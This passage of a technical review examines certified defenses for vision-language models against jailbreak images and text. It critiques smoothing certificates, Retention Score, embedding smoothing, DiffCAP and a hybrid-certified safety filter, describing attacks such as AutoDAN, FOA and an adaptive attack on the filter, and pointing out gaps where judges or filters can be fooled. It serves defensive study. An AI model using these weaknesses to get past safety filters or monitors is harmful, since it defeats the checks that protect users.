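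Researchers who measure jailbreaks sometimes combine several judges. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) uses a set of keyword rules and two guard models, and counts an answer as harmful only if at least two of the three flag it. That is reasonable for estimating an attack's success rate, where false alarms and misses both distort the result. For a certificate, it would be safer to label an answer harmful if any of the three flags it. This would reduce misses but lead to more false alarms and smaller radii.

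### Two different guarantees

The certificate on the verdict holds whatever errors the judge makes, because the theorem treats the VLM and the judge as one classifier and guarantees only that its majority label will not change. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack in which the VLM gives a harmful answer and the judge labels it harmless.

A guarantee that most answers are really harmless depends on the judge's error rates, because it needs a lower bound on $p$. Once an operator has that bound, the smoothing theorem applies directly to real harmlessness, as if a perfect judge had labeled the answers. The theorem then limits how many answers to attacked images can be harmful, so an attacker gains nothing by fooling the judge. The operator therefore needs to know the judge's error rates only on answers to noisy copies of the original image.

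People could supply the bound without assuming any error rates by reading a random sample of the answers the judge passed. If a share $s$ of the passed answers is harmful, then $p$ is at least $q(1-s)$. Suppose the votes show that $q$ is at least 0.95, and readers find nothing harmful in 100 passed answers. With the usual failure probability of 0.001, $s$ is then at most 6.7%, so $p$ is at least 0.887, and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.60. Having people read answers would be far too slow for a live service, but it could support a safety audit of a few important prompts.

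### Certificates for LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, using the harmful prompts and the image from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The prompts include requests for step-by-step instructions for robbing a bank and for a tweet calling COVID-19 a hoax. Seferis and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, as the judge. They used noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a failure probability of 0.001 and up to 10,000 noisy copies per prompt.

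They mainly wanted to know how few copies would be enough. On average, 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half the radius from 10,000. Certified accuracy, here the share of prompts with a certified harmless verdict at a given radius, was about 15% lower with 80 to 100 copies than with 10,000.

They had derived a rule that predicts such losses. With $n$ copies instead of a larger number $N$, the ratio of the average radii is approximately

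$$\frac{1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{n}}{1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{N}},$$

where $z$ is about 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. For 100 and 10,000 copies the rule gives 49%, close to the observed half. It assumes that on nearly all inputs the majority's share is at least 70%.

Most of this loss comes from the statistics of voting rather than from LLaVA. Even when every vote agrees, 100 copies certify only 47% of the radius that 10,000 do. The experiment still shows that LLaVA's verdicts are consistent enough under heavy noise for the usual certification arithmetic to apply. With 10,000 copies, its average radius was similar to those of smoothed image classifiers.

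Some prompts could not be certified at any radius. In one of the four cases that Seferis and colleagues plot, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies, so there was no harmless majority to certify. A handful of copies is enough to recognize such a prompt, so the operator can skip the full run. The operator would need a model that refuses more reliably, since more copies would only confirm the harmful majority.

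The noise itself may contribute to these failures, since much weaker noise made MiniGPT-4 give toxic answers more often. Seferis and colleagues fed the noisy images directly to LLaVA. An operator could first pass them through a diffusion denoiser, as Carlini and colleagues did for classifiers, and the certificate would remain valid.

The certified radii are too small to support Seferis and colleagues' description of the experiment as a provable defense against current image attacks on VLMs. With 10,000 copies at this noise level, no certified radius can exceed 1.60, while an attack that uses the full budget of 16/255 on a 224-by-224 image has an l2 norm fifteen times as large. The proofs therefore rule out much weaker versions of the 2023 attack but leave open whether the attack itself would succeed.

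The strength of this guarantee also depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to separate harmful from harmless answers with near-perfect accuracy, and they chose Gemma 2 as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. The main text reports no measured error rate for Gemma 2. The certificates therefore guarantee only what Gemma 2 will judge harmless, and how much they guarantee about actual harm is unknown.

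### Certifying a distance

Labeling an answer only as harmful or harmless ignores differences of degree. A firm refusal might get the same label as a refusal that still gives half of the instructions. In *CeTAD*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose instead to certify the distance in meaning between a malicious response and the intended one. They designed this "toxicity-aware" distance because the usual measure, the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, often overlooks subtle differences. For example, two sentences can discuss the same subject in nearly the same words even though only one of them helps with a crime.

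Smoothing can handle numbers as well as votes. Let $h(x)$ be any score between 0 and 1 that a system assigns to an image $x$, and let $H(x)$ be its average over noisy copies. A standard result states that

$$|H(x+\delta) - H(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.1 can move the average by at most 0.16. If a model's answers have an average toxicity of 0.10 on the original image, a perturbation of that size cannot push the average above 0.26. The theorem does not depend on how the score is computed, so the same bound would hold if another language model scored a long reply.

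Yin and colleagues call their approach "regressed certification", after regression, the prediction of numbers. It uses randomized smoothing and does not need access to the model's internals. They also add Gaussian or Laplace noise to the model's internal embeddings, which is meant to protect against changes to an image's structure as well as its individual pixels.

A certificate of this kind bounds how much the smoothed distance can change when an attacker changes the input by a limited amount. It cannot establish that any particular distance is safe, so someone still has to choose a threshold. The distance then plays the same role as the judge in Seferis and colleagues' method. If the measured distance between a dangerous answer and the intended one is small, the dangerous answer can fall within the threshold even though the proof is correct.

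Neither averaging nor voting is much help against rare failures. If one answer in a hundred is a complete set of instructions for a crime and the rest are polite refusals, the average toxicity may be only 0.01, and the model would also pass a vote.

### Retention Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2025) designed *Retention Score* to compare the jailbreak risk of different VLMs quickly, without attacking them. Unlike the other methods, their score describes a model's behavior over many generated inputs, and it does not change the deployed model.

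For images, the calculation starts with a picture and a list of provocative prompts. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes many new pictures with similar content. The VLM responds to every combination of picture and prompt, and a toxicity classifier assigns each response a probability $M_t$ of being toxic and a probability $M_{nt}$ of being non-toxic. The two add up to 1. The score is the average of

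$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max(M_{nt}-M_t,\;0)$$

over all combinations. A response that is more likely toxic than not contributes zero. A response that is certainly non-toxic contributes $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so the score can never exceed about 1.25.

A second version of the score varies the prompt. A text generator paraphrased each of 20 harmful requests 50 times, and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model judged the responses. Li, Chen and Ho computed both scores for the 13-billion-parameter versions of three open VLMs. They compared the scores with two actual attacks, the 2023 image attack at a budget of 16/255 and AutoDAN, a text attack that evolves jailbreak prompts by trial and error.

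| Model | Image score | Image attack success | Text score | Text attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

Higher scores go with lower success rates in both halves of the table. Of the three models, LLaVA is the most vulnerable to images and the least vulnerable to text, and the scores rank it the same way. The evidence is weak, though, because a random ranking of three models would match the right one a sixth of the time.

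The score predicted risk less accurately within a single model. Li, Chen and Ho tested it with generated portraits of young people, old people, women and men. For LLaVA, portraits of men had the lowest score, which should mean the highest risk, but attacks on them succeeded least often, at 52.2%. Attacks on portraits of old people succeeded most often, at 64.7%, although these portraits had the second-highest score.

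The text success rates also depend on a crude judge. Li, Chen and Ho counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. The list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical", according to the appendix of the 2024 preprint of *Retention Score*. An answer that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal, making the model seem safer than it is.

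Because the score needs only a model's outputs, Li, Chen and Ho also applied it to two commercial models of 2023. GPT-4V scored 1.206. Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.247 with its content filter off, 1.193 on the lowest filter setting, 1.238 on the middle one and 1.245 on the highest. The researchers counted every blocked request as perfectly non-toxic, so the jump from 0.247 to 1.193 reflects the filter more than the model. By these figures, GPT-4V falls between the lowest and middle settings, not between the middle and highest as they state.

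In another experiment relevant to smoothing, they gave each VLM harmful prompts with an image of pure Gaussian noise, and gave the language model it was built on the same prompts without an image. The attack success rate was 8.4 points higher for LLaVA than for its language model and 55.9 points higher for InstructBLIP, with practically no difference for MiniGPT-4. Some of the increase could come from the additional training that turned the language models into VLMs, but the result is another reason to check how a model behaves on noise before relying on a vote over noisy images.

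### Does Retention Score certify anything?

Li, Chen and Ho describe their score as a robustness certificate. Under their theorem, if the model answers a prompt harmlessly with the original image, no perturbation with an l2 norm below the image score can make the answer more likely to be toxic than non-toxic. This guarantee holds in the limit as the number of generated pictures goes to infinity.

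This cannot be true in general. For example, a VLM could answer harmlessly unless the image is almost identical to one specific altered version of a photograph, and that version could differ from the original by an l2 norm of only 0.1. Stable Diffusion will practically never generate that version, so the score will be at its maximum of 1.25. The theorem then implies that every perturbation smaller than 1.25 is harmless, even though the one of size 0.1 produces a harmful answer.

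The proof in Retention Score relies on the inequality for smoothed scores, which holds when Gaussian noise is added to an image's pixels. But Retention Score feeds the noise into Stable Diffusion, which generates new images from it. These images do not differ from the original by Gaussian noise, so the inequality doesn't apply to them without a further argument.

Even if the generated pictures were noisy copies of the original, the guarantee would be weak. The inequality would show only that the average of $\max(M_{nt}-M_t, 0)$ stays above zero. Toxic responses count as zero rather than as negative values, so a few non-toxic responses would keep the average above zero even if all the others were toxic. Seferis and colleagues' method at least guarantees that a majority of responses are non-toxic.

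The comparison with real attacks also cannot show whether the theorem holds. MiniGPT-4's score of 0.577 would correspond to a guarantee for perturbations with an l2 norm below 0.577, but the attack images could differ from the originals by many times that. The attack's 42.5% success rate is therefore compatible with the theorem, and a rate of zero would not have confirmed it.

The score is still informative as a measurement because it summarizes how toxic a model's responses are across many ordinary pictures, and it takes little compute. On four A800 GPUs, the image score took 43 minutes for MiniGPT-4 and 33 minutes for LLaVA, while the attack took 507 and 1,005 minutes. The score is faster because it skips the search for a harmful perturbation, so a model that is safe on ordinary pictures but easy to attack could get a high score.

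## Certificates for embeddings and safety filters

Smoothing requires a short list of possible outcomes, so certifying a written answer requires a judge model to sort answers into a few categories. An operator can avoid this by certifying a part of the system whose output is simpler than free text. The vision encoder outputs an embedding, which the operator can average over noisy copies of the image. A safety filter, a separate model that checks an image and prompt before the chat model answers, outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

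### Smoothing the embedding

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify embeddings in *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*. Their method, Feature-space Smoothing, makes many noisy copies of an image, encodes each one, scales every embedding to length 1 and uses their average in place of the usual embedding.

Let $f(x)$ be the ordinary embedding of a clean image and $\hat f(x)$ the smoothed one. The guarantee depends on how well the encoder copes with random noise, which Xia and colleagues measure with the score

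$$S(x) = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\varepsilon),\, f(x)\big)\big]\Big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The score is 1 if noise never changes the embedding's direction. It is an average over Gaussian noise of a number between 0 and 1, so it obeys the same limit as a share of votes. A perturbation $\delta$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, which gives

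$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the noisy embeddings have an average similarity of 0.9 to the clean one, so $S$ is 0.95. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.25 cannot push the similarity below 0.75, and one with a norm of 0.5 cannot push it below 0.48.

Most encoders learned from clean images and score poorly under this much noise. Xia and colleagues therefore add two small networks, which they call the Gaussian Smoothness Booster. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it, and a "smoothness mapper" then moves the resulting embedding closer to the clean image's embedding. The encoder stays unchanged. The bound still holds because the proof treats the three networks as one encoder.

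An image counts as protected if the guaranteed similarity is at least 0.5. The table shows the average l2 radius within which this holds, computed from 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Encoder | $\sigma = 0.25$, no booster | $\sigma = 0.25$, booster | $\sigma = 0.5$, no booster | $\sigma = 0.5$, booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
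| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The booster helps a lot, but the radii remain small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.514 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image changes each value by about a third of one brightness step. The training and test images came from the same 50 ImageNet categories, so the radii might be smaller on other images.

### What a similar embedding implies for the reply

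A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which leaves an attacker a lot of room. Xia and colleagues work out how much. Let $a$ be the similarity between the clean embedding and some target, such as the embedding of a description the attacker wants. If the attack lowers the similarity to the clean embedding to $\gamma$, the attacked embedding's similarity to the target lies between

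$$\gamma a - \sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma a + \sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a target that barely resembles the image ($a = 0.3$), the upper limit is 0.98, so the bound allows an embedding that matches the attacker's description almost perfectly.

The bound can still prove something about tasks that choose from a fixed list. In image-to-text retrieval, a system picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Let $a_1$ be the image's similarity to the best caption, $a_2$ its similarity to a rival, and $\rho$ the similarity between the two captions. The best caption keeps its lead over the rival as long as the similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings exceeds

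$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

If $a_1$ is 0.30, $a_2$ is 0.25 and $\rho$ is 0.8, the embedding must keep a similarity of 0.997. Close rivals like this are common among COCO captions, and the average certified radius for the top caption was between 0.035 and 0.141, depending on the encoder and the noise. Classification into the 50 ImageNet categories was much easier because the categories lie further apart. The average radius there was between 0.82 and 1.14, about the same as for ordinary randomized smoothing.

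In a chat model, a language model turns the embedding into a reply instead of choosing from a list, and no theorem bounds how much the reply changes when the embedding moves by a given angle. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for predictions may not cover open-ended generation.

Experiments by Xia and colleagues show that the similarity between attacked and clean embeddings is only loosely connected to whether the reply is correct. They attacked LLaVA with FOA, a method that steers the model toward describing a different picture, at a budget of 16/255. With TeCoA, an encoder hardened by training on attacked images, the average similarity was 0.674, but only 21% of captions were correct. Smoothing the ordinary encoder gave a lower similarity of 0.587, yet 65% of captions were correct. They suspect that the hardening moved TeCoA's embeddings away from those that LLaVA's language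 model had learned to use.

The certified radii above apply to the single vector that summarizes the whole image, but LLaVA's language model receives many vectors, each for a small patch. Fu and colleagues found that protecting only the summary vector is not enough when they tested CLIPure, a defense that purifies that vector directly. Against attacks at 4/255, CLIPure raised CLIP's accuracy at classifying CalTech101 images from 0% to 80.1%. It barely improved LLaVA's captions, which had a CIDEr score of 3.4 with the defense, 3.1 without it, and 115.5 on clean images.

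If an operator treats all the patch vectors as one long vector, a certificate could guarantee high overall similarity and still allow large changes to a few patches. For example, if the patch vectors have equal length and an attack reverses 1% of them, the overall similarity is still 0.98. Those few patches can contain the word or object that determines what the model writes.

### Smoothing as a practical defense for LLaVA

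Although the guarantee is weak, smoothing the encoder protected LLaVA in practice. Against FOA, the share of correct captions rose from 1% to 65%, and the share of captions that matched the attacker's target fell from 94% to 6%. When LLaVA classified images, smoothing raised its accuracy under the same attack from 3.8% to 87.2%. Doubling the attack's budget to 32/255 lowered that accuracy to 35.2%.

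These results don't come with a certificate. An attack that changes every pixel value by the full 16/255 has an l2 norm of at least 24 on images of this size, roughly 50 times the best average radius in the table. Xia and colleagues also used only eight noisy copies to keep LLaVA fast. Even if all eight embeddings matched the clean one, the lower confidence bound on $S$ would be 0.42 at the usual failure probability of 0.001, below the 0.75 needed to guarantee a similarity of 0.5.

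The protection therefore has to withstand attacks, and Xia and colleagues may not have found the strongest ones. They gave the attacker full access to the encoder and the booster, but ran the attacks on LLaVA in their original configurations, which were not designed for a smoothed encoder. In a separate test on CLIP with the booster, they directly minimized the similarity to the clean embedding. With perturbations of l2 norm 8, PGD, a standard method, left 79.8% of images above a similarity of 0.5, while APGD, a stronger one, left only 5.4%. The attacks on LLaVA could make larger changes, yet the average similarity stayed near 0.6. The tests differed in noise levels and goals, so this is only a hint that an attack designed to get past the smoothing might do much better.

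These experiments show that smoothing helps LLaVA describe an attacked picture correctly, which is evidence that it disrupts perturbations. None of them tested jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the model will refuse a harmful request.

### DiffCAP's recovery region

DiffCAP, the purifier that adds noise until an image's embedding stabilizes, is also supported by a theorem. Fu and colleagues prove that there is a "recovery region", a range of noise levels at which a classifier again gives an attacked image its original label.

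The proof uses the smoothing theorem in reverse. Cohen and colleagues fix the amount of noise and calculate how large a perturbation it can outweigh, whereas Fu and colleagues fix the perturbation and calculate how much noise is needed. Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of the clean image correctly, and $p_2$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The classifier's margin is

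$$m = \Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2).$$

At diffusion time $t$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma(t) = \sqrt{(1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t)}$ relative to the faded picture. The correct label wins the vote on the attacked image if

$$\sigma(t) > \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{m}.$$

Noise grows with $t$, so there is an earliest time $t_{\min}$ at which this holds. By the theorem, the attacked image gets its original label at every $t$ from $t_{\min}$ to 1.

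One premise is stricter than it needs to be. The theorem requires

$$\beta_{\min} \ge M, \qquad M = \log\!\left(1 + \Big(\frac{2\|\delta\|_2}{m}\Big)^2\right),$$

where $\beta_{\min}$ is the rate at which the process adds noise at the start. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their experiments. Taken literally, the theorem then covers only perturbations with an l2 norm below about $0.16\,m$. But the proof uses this condition only to make sure that $t_{\min}$ is no later than 1, and for that it is enough if the average of the starting rate and the final rate is at least $M$. The final rate is 20, so the average is 10.05, and the limit rises from $0.16\,m$ to about $76\,m$.

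The premise about the clean image is a more serious problem, because it requires the classifier to label noisy copies of that image correctly, with the same margin, at every noise level from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. At $t = 1$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 150, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. No practical classifier recognizes a picture under that much noise. The theorem's conclusion that the classifier will also recognize the attacked image is equally implausible at that noise level.

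The premise is easy to weaken, because the proof treats each noise level separately. If the classifier has a margin $m$ at one noise level, the attacked image gets its original label at that level as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma(t)\,m/2$. This bound is just the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues, and it is small at the noise levels DiffCAP uses. At $t = 0.075$, more noise than DiffCAP usually adds, a classifier that labels 99% of noisy copies correctly has a radius of about 0.3 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The weakest attack in the main experiments of Fu and colleagues has an l-infinity budget of 2/255, which allows an l2 norm of 3.

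The theorem also describes a different procedure from DiffCAP's. It concerns the most common label over many random draws of noise, while DiffCAP draws noise only once. It applies to the noisy image, but the VLM receives the image after the diffusion model has denoised it. Fu and colleagues expect the denoiser to recover the clean image but do not prove that it does.

A second theorem supports the stopping rule by showing that, if the encoder responds smoothly, an upper bound on how far the embedding moves between steps shrinks as noise accumulates. But enough noise makes all images look alike, so the movement shrinks whether or not the embedding has returned to the right place.

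### Why separate certificates for image and text do not combine

Randomized smoothing suits a safety filter better than an encoder because the filter already outputs one of two labels, which can be put to a vote. Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2025) certified filters and other safety defenses for language models, but only against changes to the text. A filter for a VLM must also withstand changes to the image.

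In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a filter against simultaneous perturbations of image and text. They concentrate on inputs whose image and text are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a meme with the caption "Look how many people love you", which is harmless with most pictures but can be cruel with some.

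Separate certificates for the image and the text may not protect against an attacker who changes both. Delattre and colleagues point out that an image certificate holds only while the text stays fixed, and a text certificate holds only while the image does. Suppose that a filter labels 90% of the noisy copies of a meme unsafe and needs more than half to block it. If changing either the image or the text alone could lower the share only to 60%, both certificates would be valid. Yet an attacker who changed both could lower the share to 30%, and the filter would not block the meme.

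### The joint theorem

Delattre and colleagues add noise to the image and the text at the same time. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, and a denoiser then removes it. Each token in a chosen region of the text has probability $\beta$, usually 0.25, of being replaced by a random token. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies of the original input that the filter labels unsafe. As in the proof for images, they look for the worst-case filter, which is the one with the same $p_A$ that labels the fewest noisy copies of the attacked input unsafe.

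That filter says "unsafe" only for noisy pairs that are typical of the original input compared with the attacked one. For a noisy text $z_1$, let

$$\gamma_1(z_1) = \frac{p(z_1 \mid \text{attacked text})}{p(z_1 \mid \text{original text})}.$$

The image has a similar ratio, and the worst filter applies a single cutoff $t$ to the product of the two. The product can therefore fall below $t$ even when the noisy text looks like the attacked version, provided the noisy image looks enough like the original. Separate cutoffs for image and text cannot reproduce this trade-off, so the separate proofs do not together give a joint proof.

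If the attacker changes the image by an l2 distance $r$, the cutoff is the value of $t$ that solves

$$\sum_{z_1} p(z_1 \mid \text{original})\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)} + \frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) = p_A.$$

With that $t$, the attacked input keeps an "unsafe" share of at least

$$V = \sum_{z_1} p(z_1 \mid \text{attacked})\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)} - \frac{r}{2\sigma}\right).$$

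The certificate holds if $V$ stays above the filter's decision threshold $\tau$ for every text change within the budget. If the text doesn't change, $\gamma_1$ is always 1 and $V$ reduces to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, the familiar result for images.

Including the image noise also makes the calculation easier. With text alone, many noisy versions have the same ratio, so a simple cutoff may not match $p_A$ exactly and the worst filter has to split a group of tied versions. Gaussian image noise is continuous and breaks these ties, so exactly one cutoff always matches $p_A$.

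The sums become much simpler if the filter blanks out tokens instead of replacing them with random ones. For an attacker who adds $d$ tokens to the end of the prompt, the appendix's formulas combine to

$$V = \beta^d\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{p_A - (1-\beta^d)}{\beta^d}\Big) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The factor $\beta^d$ is the probability that the noise blanks out all $d$ added tokens. The noisy text looks the same as it would have without the attack only if all of them are blanked out. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability is 25% for one token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five.

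### Results on hateful memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, an open VLM that applies a written safety policy and answers "Safe" or "Unsafe". They started from the Hateful Memes dataset, discarded captions that LLaVA-Guard labeled unsafe on their own, and used an image editor to remove the writing from the pictures. They kept 400 examples in which LLaVA-Guard labeled the picture and the caption safe separately but unsafe together.

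The attacker may change the image and add tokens to the end of the caption. The table gives the average certified budgets. The hybrid method's image radius applies to an attacker who adds one token.

| Certificate | Image radius (l2) | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee is only slightly weaker than either separate one. However, these averages cover only the 100 or so memes, out of 400, for which the text-only or the hybrid method certified anything.

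Three tokens are two or three short words. With five or more added tokens, Delattre and colleagues could certify almost no examples, even when the image was unchanged. With three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, they certified 38% of examples at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 36% at $\sigma = 1$. An image radius of 3.76 is larger than most certified radii, but it is about a sixth of the largest change an attack can make to a 224-by-224 image with a per-pixel limit of 16/255.

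A higher $\beta$ certifies more tokens on fewer inputs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the method certified 82% of inputs for an average of 2.3 tokens. At $\beta = 1$, it certified 41% of inputs for an average of eight tokens, the largest budget considered. Setting $\beta = 1$ replaces every token in the region with a random one, so it erases whatever the attacker added there.

These results assume that the filter adds text noise only where an attacker might have added tokens. Delattre and colleagues pad every prompt to a fixed length and treat an added suffix as replacing the padding. A deployed filter receives one continuous prompt, so it would need some other way to tell where the original request ends, and there is no original request when a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt.

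If the attacker can change any token, the average text budget falls to 0.33 tokens. Some of this drop is appropriate, because replacing "love" with "hate" in the meme's caption changes its meaning, and a good filter may need to classify the meme differently.

Delattre and colleagues also ran the method on 1,680 examples from MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of harmful requests with images. Only 7.5% paired text and an image that were harmless separately but unsafe together. On those, the average budgets were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37. The theorem doesn't require this kind of input, so the method could cover more than the 7.5% they tested.

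### A threshold of one copy in 22,000

This filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, get that label, whereas most smoothed classifiers use the majority label. Delattre and colleagues took the threshold, $\tau = 0.000046$, from Chen and colleagues' work on text.

This choice accounts for much of the certified budget. For a change to the image alone, the radius is

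$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

With a majority vote, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the second term is zero. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.000046 adds $3.91\,\sigma$ to the radius. With $\sigma = 1$, an input that LLaVA-Guard labels unsafe on exactly half of its noisy copies has a radius of 0 under a majority vote and 3.91 under the low threshold. Even an input that LLaVA-Guard passes on 99% of its noisy copies would be certified "unsafe" under the low threshold, with a radius of about 1.6.

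The threshold matters even more for text. The next table, which is not in the paper, uses the simplified formula to show the best possible case, in which all 10,000 noisy copies of the original input are classified as unsafe. It assumes $\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a failure probability of 0.01, as Delattre and colleagues do. Random replacement gives nearly the same limits when the vocabulary is large.

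| Added tokens | Lowest possible unsafe share, image unchanged | Largest image radius, $\tau = 0.000046$ | Largest image radius, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 24.95% | 6.5 | none |
| 3 | 1.52% | 4.6 | none |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.7 | none |

The low threshold makes a text budget possible, because a majority vote could not certify the filter against even one added token at this setting.

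Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative because the certificate fails only if the "unsafe" share drops almost to zero. The threshold makes the filter cautious, since the filter blocks anything that looks slightly suspicious. But it also makes the certificate easier to obtain, as they note.

The smoothed filter should raise more false alarms, since it should block a harmless photograph and question if LLaVA-Guard mislabels them on just one noisy copy in 10,000. Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless inputs. They checked that Gaussian noise alone does not lead to "unsafe" verdicts, but give no figures, and their accuracy results are for unsafe memes. Without a false-alarm rate, the certified budgets are little evidence that the filter is usable, because a filter that blocked everything would also have a perfect certificate for every unsafe input.

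Applying such a low threshold also takes many noisy copies. Suppose an attack lowers the share of "unsafe" verdicts to just above the threshold, where the certificate still counts the input as blocked. With 10,000 copies, the operator would see no "unsafe" verdict 63% of the time and might let the input through. Catching it 99% of the time takes about 100,000 copies.

### An attack on the certified filter

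Delattre and colleagues then tested their own filter against an adaptive attack that accounts directly for the smoothing. The attack alternates between optimizing the added tokens and the image to raise the share of noisy copies that LLaVA-Guard labels safe. They ran it for 20 steps on 20 examples and estimated the share from 1,000 noisy copies.

Within the certified budgets, the "safe" share reached 74.3%. Tripling the image budget raised it only to 76.6%, while four extra tokens raised it to 90.2%. To get past the filter, the attack would need more than 99.995%, so it did not break the certificate. (The paper also describes these figures as the percentage of trials in which the attack crossed the threshold, but that would contradict its conclusion.)

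A correct proof rules out successful attacks within the certified budgets, so the results beyond those budgets are more informative. They suggest that the filter tolerates larger image changes than the certificate covers, or that the attack was weak, but it is hard to tell which with 20 examples and 20 steps. The estimates are also too coarse to detect a narrow success, because 1,000 copies are too few to distinguish a "safe" share of 99.99% from one of 99.999%.

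The attack also shows how much a filter's decision depends on its threshold. A filter that followed the majority would have let through an input with a "safe" share of 74.3%, even though the attacker stayed within the budgets certified for the lower threshold.

### Hiding parts of the input

MMCert, an earlier certificate for models with several kinds of input, hides parts of the input instead of adding noise. It runs the model on many random selections of input elements, such as text tokens and image patches, and combines the results. If an attacker alters only a few elements, many of the selections will contain none of them. The guarantee holds up to a limited number of altered elements, however much each one changes, so it suits attacks that replace part of an image better than attacks that alter every pixel slightly.

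Delattre and colleagues tried this approach on about 100 of their memes, and it certified none. When they kept half of the elements, LLaVA-Guard labeled only 12% of the selections unsafe on average, because a meme's meaning often depends on a particular word and a particular part of the picture, and hiding either one makes the meme look harmless.

Delattre and colleagues seem to have held MMCert to a higher threshold than their own method, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. They report that no meme's "unsafe" share exceeded the certification threshold, but the average share was 12%, so at least some memes must have exceeded 0.0046%, the threshold for their own method. MMCert would probably have done badly anyway. When half of the elements remain, a single altered token appears in half of the selections and could lower the "unsafe" share by up to 50 percentage points, far more than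 the 12% average.

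## What the defenses cost ordinary users

Most images that people upload to a chat service are not attacks, but a defense that purifies images or votes over noisy copies processes all of them. Ordinary users may get less accurate answers or have harmless requests refused. The defense also takes time and increases computing costs.

### Reading text in images

Fu and colleagues measured how several defenses affect LLaVA-1.5 (7B), a small open model, on clean images. In the table, TextVQA and VQAv2 scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly, and COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr scores for captions. FARE is a version of the CLIP image encoder hardened by training on attacked images, here with an attack budget of 2/255 or 4/255. Each figure comes from 500 images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

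| Defense | TextVQA | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 74.5 | 115.5 | 77.5 |
| Trainable JPEG | 34.6 | 68.8 | 113.3 | 74.8 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 67.3 | 106.5 | 65.5 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3 | 70.3 | 120.4 | 75.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 31.9 | 71.7 | 109.9 | 71.1 |
| FARE (4/255) | 27.6 | 68.3 | 102.4 | 61.6 |

The questions in TextVQA are about writing in photographs, while those in VQAv2 are about pictures in general. With DiffPure, LLaVA lost 44% of its accuracy on TextVQA but only 10% on VQAv2. With DiffCAP, which usually adds less noise, it lost 24% and 6%. The small open model OpenFlamingo lost similar shares on TextVQA, where its accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.6% with DiffPure and to 18.6% with DiffCAP.

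The purifier causes this loss whether or not anyone has attacked the image. With DiffPure, LLaVA scored 22.2% on images attacked at 4/255, slightly more than on clean ones. DiffPure also changes a picture more than such an attack does. The attack could change each brightness value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Judging by the average signal-to-noise ratios that Fu and colleagues report for attacked COCO images, DiffPure's output typically differs from the clean original by about 14 steps, and DiffCAP's by about 8.

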